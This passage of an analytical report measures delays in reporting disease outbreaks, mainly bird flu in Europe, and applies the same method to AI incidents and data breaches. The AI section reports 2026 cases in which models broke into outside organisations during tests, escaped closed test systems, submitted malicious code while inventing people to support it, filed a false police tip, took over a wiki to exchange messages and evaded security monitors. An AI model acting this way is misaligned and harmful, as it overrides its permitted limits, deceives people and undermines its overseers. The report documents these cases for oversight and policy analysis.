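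Comparing diseases provides better evidence. The increase was larger for diseases that WHO lists as risks to travellers, which are the most likely to provoke bans, than for vaccine-preventable diseases such as cholera and polio. A general improvement in surveillance should have raised both. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because an improvement aimed at diseases like influenza could produce the same pattern.

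The increase appeared among countries isolated from the United States and its allies, but not among those isolated from China or Russia. Ge's explanation is that the feared bans come mainly from Western powers. This fits the restrictions of 2020 and 2021, when countries politically distant from the United States and its allies faced more bans and those distant from China and Russia faced fewer. But countries that often vote against the United States tend to vote with China and Russia, so the results for the two groups are partly the same finding. Something else that countries distant from the West had in common after 2005 could also explain these results.

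Like the meningitis study, Ge's test does not directly measure speed, because it counts bulletins. If a country reported three outbreaks a year before and after the reform but cut its delay from 60 days to 10, the count would not change. If a country reported more outbreaks, the count would rise even if every report was late.

### What the three studies show together

Reluctance probably prevents or delays some reports. Each of the three studies has a serious weakness, but the weaknesses are unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if they all made governments look reluctant. Poverty could explain some of the results in *Concealing Disease*, epidemic cycles or the new reporting method could partly explain the meningitis results, and better surveillance after SARS could explain Ge's results.

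The size of the effect on delays is unknown. Only *Concealing Disease* measured timing, and it compared different countries. The other two studies used changes over time, which is a better design, but they measured whether and how often countries reported, not how quickly. The findings support the claim that incentives matter, but they do not show what share of the 32-day median delay to public communication is due to reluctance.

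The two causes may also be impossible to separate completely, because reluctance can lead to weak surveillance. As Laxminarayan and colleagues point out, a country that gains little from reporting has little reason to look for outbreaks. Researchers who compare only countries with equally good surveillance will miss this effect. Local officials can be reluctant too. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists described political and bureaucratic obstacles below the national level, as well as shortages of staff and diagnostic tests.

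Researchers could start to separate inability from reluctance by measuring how long discovery and notification each take before and after a sudden change in the reward for reporting, such as a new vaccine stockpile. Suppose that before the stockpile, discovery took 25 days and notification another 20. If notification falls to 6 days within a few months while discovery stays at 25, reluctance probably accounted for about 14 days of the delay. If discovery then falls to 12 days over the next five years, the new reward may have led the ministry to look harder for outbreaks. Outbreaks of a disease the stockpile doesn't cover, in the same countries and years, would show how much of either change would have happened anyway.

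## How to compare countries on a single disease, using bird flu in Europe

European countries differ widely in how quickly they report bird flu, although they report the same disease to the same organisation under the same rules. The best evidence is *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* (Vercher, Pleydell and colleagues, 2026), which covers 12,166 outbreaks in 32 countries from 2006 to 2023. It is less clear why they differ, and the public can't tell from the paper which countries are slow.

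### Why a single disease makes a fairer comparison

Detection times vary widely between diseases, so a country can look slow in a study of many diseases merely because of which diseases it has. Comparing only bird flu removes this problem, and comparing only European countries reduces differences in wealth and laboratories. The countries also enter the same types of dates in the same database, the World Animal Health Information System (WAHIS) of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH).

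The sample of 12,166 outbreaks is about 35 times the size of Kluberg and colleagues'. If all the outbreaks were independent, it could detect a hazard ratio as small as 1.05 between two groups of equal size, according to the sample-size formula used for press freedom. But outbreaks in one country share the same vets, laboratories and officials, so for questions about national governments the sample is closer to 32 observations, one per country. France, Germany and Hungary account for 56% of the outbreaks.

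Some differences remain because each country supplies its own start dates for outbreaks. The delay runs from the suspected start of an outbreak to its first appearance in WAHIS, so a country that counts from the vet's first visit will look faster than one that counts from the first dead bird.

The delay also ends with an official report, which may not be the first public news of the outbreak. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting* tested seven systems that search the news and other informal sources. Together, they detected H5N1 outbreaks in animals an average of 13.5 days before the official report (95% interval 7.1–19.9), although the sample was small.

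### What countries have to report

WOAH's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* requires countries to notify the organisation of certain events within 24 hours. These include the first outbreak of a listed disease in a country or zone, the disease's return after the country has declared the last event over, and the arrival of a new strain. The country then sends weekly reports until it has eradicated the disease or the situation is stable enough for reports every six months.

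The code's 2024 edition doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. WOAH's *Disease Notification Table* (2020) counts them from confirmation of the disease. A draft revision, WOAH's *Notification of Diseases and Provision of Epidemiological Information*, would add this starting point to the code and define a stable situation as one in which new cases, deaths and spread have levelled off. WOAH (2026) invited comments on the draft until 3 July. Under either version, a country can take weeks to confirm an outbreak and still meet the deadline.

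Vercher and colleagues call an outbreak primary if it first appears in an immediate notification, and secondary if it first appears in a follow-up report. They count 590 primary outbreaks, so about 95% of the outbreaks in the sample are secondary. The results therefore mostly describe how quickly countries report further outbreaks in an epidemic they have already announced.

Countries reported 44.9% of the primary outbreaks on the day a laboratory confirmed them. Vercher and colleagues treat same-day reporting as the international standard, but the standard allows 24 hours, so a country has until 4 pm on Tuesday to report an outbreak confirmed at 4 pm on Monday. When confirmation came between Monday and Thursday, countries most often reported the next day. The share of outbreaks reported within 24 hours is therefore probably higher than 44.9%.

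### How the model works

The survival model gets the reporting rate for each day of the delay by multiplying four things:

daily reporting rate = baseline for that day × country × features of the outbreak × weekday or holiday

The baseline reporting rate is a flexible curve that rises to 0.28 on day 11, falls to 0.13 by day 30 and levels off at about 0.05. A rate of *h* means that an outbreak not yet reported has a 1 − e^(−*h*) chance of being reported that day, so these rates correspond to about 24%, 12% and 5%. If a country has not reported an outbreak within a month, it is hard to predict when it will.

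The weekday factor changes from day to day while an outbreak remains unreported. The chance of a report on day 11 rises from 24% to about 42% if that day is a Friday, and drops to about 3% if it is a Sunday.

The model also pulls weak effects towards zero, which reduces the risk of chance findings but tends to make countries with little data look average. Finland had only two outbreaks in the sample and Luxembourg six, so an average result for either would be weak evidence of how quickly it reports.

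### How long reports take

The median reporting delay for bird flu outbreaks in Europe was 10 days, but a tenth of outbreaks took more than 45 days to report. The slowest 1% took more than 163 days, and one took 604.

Countries reported 26% of the outbreaks within a week. According to the paper's results, 74% were still unreported after seven days, but according to its discussion, countries had reported 74% by then. The results must be right, because the median reporting time was 10 days, so countries can have reported no more than about half of the outbreaks by day 7.

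The mistake matters because Vercher and colleagues present the 74% as consistent with the duty to send weekly reports. But the 26% doesn't measure compliance either, because the delay starts when somebody first suspects an outbreak, and sampling and testing can take more than a week before the outbreak is confirmed and can be reported.

The table shows the main hazard ratios. A ratio below 1 means slower reporting.

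| Circumstance | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.12 (0.10–0.15) |
| Saturday | 0.16 (0.14–0.19) |
| One of the slowest countries | 0.25 (0.17–0.35) |
| National holiday | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) |
| Outbreak in wild rather than domestic birds | 0.51 (0.49–0.54) |
| Wednesday | 0.78 (0.70–0.93) |
| Friday | 1.94 (1.77–2.29) |
| Fastest country | 4.2 (2.7–5.9) |

### Weekends and heavy caseloads

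Officials seem to submit their pending reports on Fridays and report little until Monday. More weekend staff could shorten the delay by a few days for some outbreaks. But weekends can't explain a delay of 45 days, or much of the difference between countries, since every country has them.

Reporting took about twice as long when a country had reported many outbreaks in the previous four weeks as when it had reported few. Overworked staff are a likely reason. Secondary outbreaks, which make up most of a large epidemic, also have a looser deadline, but the effect remained after the model accounted for this.

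*Evaluation of global outbreak surveillance performance for high pathogenicity avian influenza* (Kim, Fournié and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure, the number of birds that had died by the time a country first notified WOAH of an outbreak, and found signs of strain. In high-income countries, the odds of notification before any bird had died were 40% lower during clusters of outbreaks than at other times.

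A heavy caseload doesn't have to slow reporting, however. Vercher and colleagues cite *Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection* (Altmann, Wadl and colleagues, 2011) as finding a similar effect, but reporting in that outbreak eventually became faster. The outbreak struck Germany in May 2011. Before it, local health departments' reports took a median of 7 days to reach the national institute, and the law allowed them up to 16. The median rose to 8 days in the first weeks of the outbreak, then fell to 3 after the health departments agreed to report every working day from 23 May.

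Daily reports might similarly help with bird flu, and case numbers are still high. *Avian influenza overview December 2025–February 2026* (Barbezange, Buczkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,514 detections in Europe in three months. Of these, 84% were in wild birds, which countries report more slowly.

Slow reports can also make an epidemic seem to be ending when it isn't. *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* (Xiang and Zhu, 2026) examined bird flu reports from around the world. Of the outbreaks in a given week that countries would report within a year, WAHIS contained only 7.6% when the week ended and 78% four weeks later.

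### How much countries differ

On any given day, the fastest country was about 17 times as likely to report an outbreak as one of the slowest (hazard ratios of 4.2 and 0.25). Expected delays differed less, by up to about eight times, partly because a high hazard ratio saves little time in the first days. The expected delay was less than 10 days in six countries and more than 20 days in eleven, and in four of those it was more than 35 days.

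Kim and colleagues also found large differences between countries. They compared the number of deaths at first notification, which doesn't depend on the start dates that countries supply. Flock size explained 15% of the variation in deaths. Adding the country raised this to 38%, while farm type, season and clusters of outbreaks together added only about one percentage point. But deaths also depend on how well farms stop the virus from spreading, so a high count doesn't always mean late detection.

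In Vercher and colleagues' model, reporting was faster in countries with higher income per person and in areas with more poultry. Raising income by one unit on the model's scale, probably one standard deviation, raised the daily reporting rate by about 27%. The same increase in poultry density raised it by about 8%. Areas with many poultry farms may have better-trained staff and test more often.

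Countries took a mean of 15.5 days to report bird flu in domestic birds and 27.4 days in wild birds. This is rough evidence that fear of trade bans isn't the main cause of delay. A country can lose its official disease-free status and some of its exports after an outbreak in poultry, whereas an infection in wild birds doesn't affect that status, so if fear of bans were the main cause, countries should report poultry outbreaks more slowly.

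Fear of trade bans could still delay some poultry reports. Farmers watch their flocks every day, while nobody watches most wild birds, and this difference could hide the delay. A better test would compare the poultry outbreak that ends a country's disease-free status with later ones, after accounting for the stricter reporting deadline on the first.

### Why stable countries with little corruption seem slower

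Surprisingly, countries with better control of corruption or greater political stability tended to report more slowly. Each step up either scale was associated with a daily reporting rate about 16% lower. For corruption, the interval runs from 1% to 29%, so the effect could be negligible.

Vercher and colleagues suggest that well-run bureaucracies check reports more thoroughly. They also cite Tsai and colleagues as evidence that transparency can slow reporting, but the gap Tsai and colleagues measured can widen simply because a free press publishes sooner.

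The finding also doesn't mean that states with little corruption report more slowly than corrupt ones. The model has a separate effect for each country, which absorbs most of the lasting differences between them. Suppose country A always has a good corruption score and takes 20 days to report, while country B always has a poor score and takes 10. The country effects can account for that whole difference without the corruption score. The finding therefore depends mainly on how a country's delays change when its score changes. Some lasting differences may still affect the result, because the model pulls the country effects towards zero.

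This model, like those of McAlarnen and colleagues, leaves out the year, which makes changes over time easy to misread. Animal disease reporting became faster over much of this period. If a country's stability score fell while its laboratories were improving, the model would associate lower stability with faster reports. The income result has the same weakness. Adding year effects would be a simple check.

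Another possibility is that countries report more of their minor outbreaks as their governments improve. Suppose a country reports 100 outbreaks on large farms, with an average delay of 8 days. After a reform, it also reports 100 outbreaks in backyard flocks, with an average delay of 20 days. Its average delay rises from 8 days to 14, although it reports farm outbreaks as quickly as before. The model separates wild from domestic birds, but not large farms from backyard flocks.

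There is no direct evidence that this happened, but countries differ in which infections they look for. *Using surveillance data for early warning modelling of highly pathogenic avian influenza* notes that some countries, such as Denmark, don't test every wild bird in an area with a known outbreak. WAHIS records the type of farm and the number of animals for many outbreaks, so researchers could repeat the analysis using only large commercial farms. If the link with corruption and stability disappeared, fuller disclosure would become a more likely explanation.

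### How Europe compares with the rest of the world

*Analysing WAHIS Animal Health Immediate Notifications to Understand Global Reporting Trends* (Lin, Beltran-Alcrudo and colleagues, 2023) found a worldwide median of 11 days from the start of an event to the report. It covered more than 3,200 events from 2005 to early 2021, across all listed diseases of land animals. The yearly median fell from 14 days in 2005 to 9 in 2020.

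Europe's 10 days for bird flu and the 11 days worldwide are not directly comparable, because they cover different kinds of report. Lin and colleagues included only immediate notifications in the worldwide figure, while most of the European bird flu outbreaks first appeared in follow-up reports.

| Reports | Median days to confirmation | Median days from confirmation to report | Median total days |
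|---|---|---|---|
| New events, all listed diseases, worldwide | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| New events, all listed diseases, Europe | 4 | 3 | not given |
| New events, all listed diseases, low-income countries | 13 | 8 | not given |
| All bird flu outbreaks, Europe, 2006–2023 | not given | not given | 10 |
| All bird flu outbreaks, worldwide, since 2017 | not given | not given | 14 |

For new events, Europe was the fastest region at both stages, but only 36% of its notifications came within a day of confirmation, compared with 31% worldwide. The closest comparison for bird flu is Xiang and Zhu's worldwide median of 14 days, because it also includes follow-up reports. But that median covers a later period and includes Europe's own outbreaks.

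### What hiding the countries' names costs

Vercher and colleagues hid the countries' names because naming slow countries could stigmatise them for practices they have since changed, lead to trade barriers, and discourage openness in future. Kim and colleagues also hid the names, in line with WOAH's guidance.

The third and strongest reason is that countries supply the start dates themselves, so a public ranking would tempt them to enter later dates or leave out slow outbreaks. Their measured delays would then fall even though they reported no faster.

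But without country names, a farmer or a member of parliament can't find out whether their country is one of the four with expected delays of more than 35 days. Readers also can't check whether the countries that report late are the ones where many birds die before notification, or whether they have weak laboratories or strong reasons to avoid reporting. Vercher and colleagues propose sending each country its recommendations confidentially, which would help ministries that are willing to act on them but wouldn't put public pressure on the rest.

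Hiding the countries' names also protects them only partly, because WAHIS is public. Anyone with the time and skill can download the reports, remove the duplicates and calculate each country's raw delays.

WOAH could instead name countries only in results for the time from laboratory confirmation to the report. Its 24-hour deadline covers this period, which depends less on a country's ability to detect disease. WAHIS usually lacks confirmation dates for secondary outbreaks, so WOAH would first have to collect them. WOAH has made a similar change before. It published members' comments on its draft standards anonymously for two rounds, then decided to add their names in 2026. Being named as slow to report would harm a country more than being named as the source of a comment, so members would probably resist it more.

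## How to measure delay in the reporting of AI incidents

Researchers can date AI incidents much as they date outbreaks. In seven incidents from 2026 with usable dates, the public learned what the AI system had done 5 days to about 8 months afterwards. In the two slowest cases, nearly all of that time passed before the developer noticed anything. The new laws on AI incidents set reporting deadlines, but these run only from when the developer learns of the incident.

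### Which dates to record

An AI incident has five stages:

- the act, when the system first causes harm or goes outside its permitted limits
- discovery, when someone at the developer or the organisation testing the system first recognises this
- notice to the affected party, such as a company whose servers the system entered
- notice to an authority
- public disclosure, the first report that anyone can read

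In an AI incident, the model's act takes the place of the onset of an outbreak. It is usually easier to date, because AI developers keep transcripts of what their models did. But developers sometimes publish only the month, and a researcher should then calculate the shortest and longest possible delay.

Most outbreak studies have no milestone equivalent to notifying the affected party. For AI incidents, researchers should record the date of this notice separately, because a company that doesn't know about a break-in can't replace its stolen passwords. The affected party may also be the first to discover the incident, so researchers should record who discovered it as well as when.

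### Seven incidents from 2026

The dates below come from the developers' and testers' own accounts and from press reports. "Not given" means those accounts leave out the date.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Affected party told | Authority told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations (earliest case) | April, day not given | 24 July | 27 July (one of the three not yet reached) | not given | 30 July |
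| An Anthropic model breaks into a fourth target | January, day not given | August, day not given | by 9 September, day not given | not given | 9 September |
| OpenAI's models reach the internet from a closed test system | 26 May | late May, day not given | not given | not given | 21 July |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11 July | by 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 21 July | not given | 16 July |
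| Models in a UK government test target real people | 25 July | 28 July | before publication, day not given | the tester is a government body | 4 August |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | not given | 7 October | 7 October (the same police) | 9 October |
| An OpenAI research model reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | not given | not given | 25 September |

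These dates give the following delays, in days:

| Incident | Act to discovery | Discovery to public disclosure | Total | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest of three | 85–114 | 6 | 91–120 | discovery |
| Anthropic, fourth | 182–242 | 9–39 | 221–251 | discovery |
| OpenAI, internet access | 0–5 | 51–56 | 56 | disclosure |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 0–5 | 0–5 | 5 | unclear |
| UK government test | 3 | 7 | 10 | disclosure |
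| Anthropic, false tip | unknown | unknown | 83 | unclear |
| OpenAI, research model | 0 | 5 | 5 | disclosure |

Meta in August and Google in September also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The confirmations give only the end date of each delay, so these cases can't be added without the dates of the break-ins.

### When discovery depends on someone looking

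Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found its break-ins by searching old transcripts. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had identified three break-ins by 24 July. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

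Anthropic took 84 to 113 days to start looking, then only seven days to find the break-ins and tell the public. Another of the three break-ins happened in June, according to Casar (2026), a letter to Anthropic from the US congressman Greg Casar. Its discovery delay is only 24 to 53 days, but this doesn't mean it was easier to detect, because the same search found both. When one search finds several incidents, the oldest has the longest delay.

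The first search also missed a break-in. It covered 141,006 test runs but left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found this fourth case in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no other incident as severe.

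As with the chikungunya outbreak around Rome, a more thorough investigation made the measured delay longer. The size of the increase depends on whether the four break-ins count as one incident or four. All of them happened in tests built by the same outside firm, and in each case a configuration mistake had left internet access open. If they count as a single incident, it began in January and became public on 30 July, 180 to 210 days later. On 30 July, a researcher would have calculated a delay of 91 to 120 days, because nobody yet knew about the January case.

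It seems best to count each affected target separately and record the shared cause. This keeps the delays comparable with those of other incidents, and researchers can still group the cases by cause when calculating the uncertainty of an average.

### When staff notice but the news does not travel

OpenAI's incident has at least five possible discovery dates. The incident happened while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in systems that were supposed to be closed off from the internet. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which appears in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

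| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew or did | Days after first internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees a model using the internet without permission | 0–5 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test | 32 |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the models' activity causes an outage | 40 |
| 19 July | A security alert starts an investigation | 54 |
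| 20 July | Investigators link the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face | 55 |

If discovery means that somebody first recognised the problem, it happened in late May, and disclosure was by far the longest stage. If it means that the company understood what had happened, it came on 20 July, so discovery took 55 days and disclosure took one day. A researcher using the second date would conclude that OpenAI was slow to notice the problem and very quick to tell the public.

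The earlier date is better for measuring delay, because by late May someone at OpenAI had seen the models do what the test was meant to prevent. But the long delay measured from that date is not good evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant the earlier activity was. The staff on call on 27 June did have a chance to stop the test but decided not to, and the break-in at Hugging Face began 14 days later.

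A sixth useful date would therefore be the day the news reached someone with the authority to stop the system and tell outsiders. A long wait before that day points to poor internal communication, while a long wait after it is more consistent with reluctance to disclose. Health researchers face the same problem when a district office knows about an outbreak but the ministry does not.

The known discovery date can also change after the first disclosure. The late-May sighting seems to have become public only with OpenAI's full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. An estimate made in July would have put discovery almost two months too late.

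### When someone else reports first

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

The public therefore learned of the break-in after 5 days and of OpenAI's role after 10. A researcher should use the first figure to measure how quickly people get a warning. The second is fairer for comparing developers, because the first would give OpenAI credit for Hugging Face's speed.

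Something similar may have happened with DSEwiki, a small German wiki that a group of AI agents took over and used for exchanging messages. A report described the takeover on 4 September, and OpenAI then confirmed that its models were involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The UK incident shows that outsiders can also discover an incident first without knowing what they have found. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the models internet access. One of them tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. The *Incident Report* from AISI dates the models' unauthorised actions to 25–28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

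Discovery may have come up to three days earlier if we count the volunteer maintainer who refused the code, or the member of the public who suspected it was malicious, as the discoverer. But neither had an obvious way of knowing that a government test was behind the code. The date of AISI's alert is therefore the better discovery date for the AI incident, and the refusal is worth recording separately as the first sign of trouble.

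The proposed code was also visible to anyone on GitHub, which hosted the project, but this hardly counts as public disclosure because readers would have seen only a suspicious contribution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's public report to 4 August, a week after the alert. AISI used part of that week to work with GitHub on removing what the models had left behind and notifying the users the models had contacted. Some delay before disclosure can therefore help the people affected.

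### When the discovery date is missing

On 18 July, an Anthropic model that was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

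CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notice to the police to 7 October, 81 days after its AI model submitted the tip. The police complained of a two-month delay, which if anything understates the wait. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also reports their complaint that nobody told them for months.

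Without the discovery date, we can't tell whether the 81-day delay was a failure of monitoring or a failure to report. If Anthropic found the tip on 6 October, it told the police the next day, and the whole problem was detection. If it found the tip on 20 July, it waited 79 days to tell the police.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved, but did not say when. It also did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons to withhold names, but not obviously to withhold the dates on which Anthropic discovered each case and told the organisation.

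OpenAI's September incident has the opposite gap, because the reports give the discovery time in minutes but no date for notice to the affected party. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that a model in training found a way to reach a public chatbot, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. An automatic monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later, according to a Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI told the public on 25 September. Neither report makes clear whether it told the company that runs the chatbot.

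### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the largest AI models since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, counted in days, to the rule for general-purpose models.

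| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent risks a suitable authority such as the police | Only through anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
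| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Only through the office's yearly reports |
| AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | The developer learns of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
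| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same as under Article 55 | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems, whose main duties start in December 2027 at the earliest) | The provider learns of a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | The national market surveillance authority | No duty to publish |

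These deadlines resemble those in the International Health Regulations, which also start only when a report reaches the national authorities. A developer could take 182 days to notice a break-in and still meet all these deadlines by reporting it the next morning. For Anthropic's four break-ins, the deadlines would have covered only a small part of the total delay.

The date of discovery therefore affects legal deadlines as well as the measured delay. Suppose a 15-day reporting deadline had applied to the incident in which OpenAI's models reached the internet. If the clock had started in late May, the report would have been due by 15 June at the latest, more than a month before the public announcement. If it had started on 20 July, the report would have been due by 4 August. New York's wording leaves room for the same dispute over when the clock starts, because a company can take weeks to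 determine that something its staff have seen is a safety incident.

SB 53 probably didn't require any of the seven incidents to be reported. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and none of the accounts mentions an injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's July incident comes closest. The Next Web cites an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, which found that the models evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

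The European rules have a different gap. The Next Web points out that Article 55's duties begin only once a developer places a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was for internal research only. Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests of the kind it runs before releasing a model. Article 55 may therefore miss incidents that happen before release, when developers deliberately switch off some safeguards to see what a model can do.

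None of these rules requires a developer to tell the affected party, although other laws may, for example if personal data leaks. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether developers meet the deadlines, because the reports are confidential. An authority could solve much of this problem by publishing the number of days from the act to its discovery, and from discovery to the report, for each incident. It could do this without naming the developer or describing the weakness.

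### Delays in AI incident databases

Nobody seems to have published a study of how far AI incident databases lag behind the events they record. Such a study would have to separate the time from the event to the first public report, which depends partly on developers and testers, from the time between that report and the database entry, which depends only on the database.

The date on a database entry can be later than the date an incident became public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but the break-ins happened between April and July and became public on 30 July. A researcher who used the entry's date as the date of public disclosure would overestimate the delay by 33 days. For the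 earliest break-in, in April, the calculated delay would be 124 to 153 days instead of 91 to 120.

The monitor isn't necessarily slow. The entry mentions changes at Anthropic that followed the break-ins, so its date may come from news about the company's 31 August update, and an earlier entry could exist. This is a reason to read the reports behind a database's date before using it.

Late entries also distort counts. The January break-in could not have appeared in any database before September, so a chart of incidents by date of act, drawn in the summer, would have shown one too few for January. A chart by date of disclosure would have placed the break-in in the third quarter. To measure the lag properly, a researcher could take incidents with first-hand dates and record when each one first appeared in each of several databases. Incidents that a database never lists should stay in the calculation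 as censored observations.

### How much seven incidents can tell us

The median total delay in the seven incidents is 56 days, compared with the 32 days that Kluberg and colleagues found for outbreaks, but seven incidents are too few for the comparison to mean much. If they were independent random draws, the chance that all seven would fall on the same side of the true median is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%, so the range from the shortest to the longest delay would contain the true median about 98% of the time. Leaving out the shortest and longest delays would lower this to 87.5%, so a 95% interval has to cover the full range, from 5 days to as many as 251.

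Even that is too optimistic, because the incidents are not independent. In three of the seven, Anthropic was reporting on itself, and three involve OpenAI. Two of Anthropic's share a cause, two of OpenAI's belong to the same chain of events, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search.

The shorter delay seen by autumn is also weak evidence that reporting has become faster. OpenAI disclosed its September incident after 5 days, compared with 56 days for its models' internet access in May. But any September incident that takes as long to find as Anthropic's January break-in will not be known before March 2027.

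Most of the dates come from the organisations responsible for the incidents, and outsiders can rarely check them. Hugging Face is the main exception, because it detected the break-in itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in METR to investigate. This may produce better dates for those cases, but not for incidents that a developer never mentions.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents go undisclosed. Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year models it used internally had acted outside their permitted environment, and whether it had told any government body, affected party or the public. In his letter of 2 September, he complained that the company's response had not addressed the question. The answer would be more useful than dates for several more incidents, because undisclosed incidents can distort a median delay just as concealed outbreaks do.

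## How to predict which AI developers and jurisdictions will report fastest

Developers that continuously check what their models do will probably discover incidents fastest, and incidents that outsiders can see will probably become public fastest. Both predictions are based mainly on outbreak research, with some support from studies of how companies disclose data breaches. The evidence isn't yet sufficient to rank individual developers, and ranking jurisdictions is even harder because the same few companies operate in most of them.

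### How quickly companies disclose data breaches

The outbreak studies are about governments, while many AI incidents begin inside a company. Data breaches, in which someone gains access to personal data without permission, are a closer comparison. The company may be the only one that knows of the breach, and reporting it could drive away customers and, if the company is publicly traded, lower its share price.

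*Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (Xu and Nguyen, 2022) covers 2,123 reports that organisations filed with California's attorney general from 2012 to 2020. The median time was 20 days from breach to identification, 44 days from identification to notice, and 102 days from breach to notice. The first two figures don't add up to the third, partly because the medians of two stages needn't sum to the median of the whole, and partly because 37% of the reports lacked a date needed to calculate the time to identification.

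*Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches* (Jia, Pan and Shan, 2026) found a much shorter median delay of 30 days for 19,255 U.S. breaches. It counted from the date of the breach or of its discovery, which probably explains much of the difference. Breaches by insiders took about 79 days longer to report than others. Insiders are hard to catch because they use access the company gave them. An AI model that misuses its permissions does the same, so those incidents may take longer to find than ones that set off an alarm.

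Companies seem to have become slower to report data breaches. In California, the median time from breach to notice rose from 54.5 days in 2012 to 146 in 2020. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses the public registers of eight states and corrects for recent breaches not yet reported. Average delays lengthened after 2017 in California, Indiana and Maine, but not in Montana. The share of breaches reported in the quarter they happened fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021.

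Avanzi and colleagues could not tell whether companies had become slower to discover breaches or slower to report them. The Californian averages are weak evidence of slower reporting. Between 2012 and 2020, the mean time from breach to notice rose by 77 days, but the mean time from breach to identification rose by only 25. The evidence is weak because the two averages cover different sets of breaches. For the whole period, the difference between the two means is 88 days, but when Xu and Nguyen measured the time from identification to notice directly, the mean was 62 days.

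Companies also time their announcements of data breaches to coincide with other news. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (2022) found that they announced 4.44% more breaches on days when the amount of other news was predictably one standard deviation above average. The median fall in a company's market value was $347 million on days with average news and $85 million on the busier days. Waiting for a busy news day might add only a few days to the delay, but it shows that fear of losses affects when companies disclose breaches.

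### Did laws and deadlines make companies faster?

Companies seem to use much of the time the law gives them. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) reports that US companies on average took the maximum time allowed to notify the people affected.

The table compares several measured delays with the time allowed. The figures for health data come from HIPAA Journal (2017), the UK figures from *businesses lag on data breach response times* (2019), and the figures for companies that file with the US securities regulator from Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules*.

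| Breaches | Time allowed | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| US health data, January–June 2017 | 60 days from discovery | Mean of 54.5 days from discovery |
| California, 2012–2020 | "Most expedient time possible" | Median of 44 days from identification |
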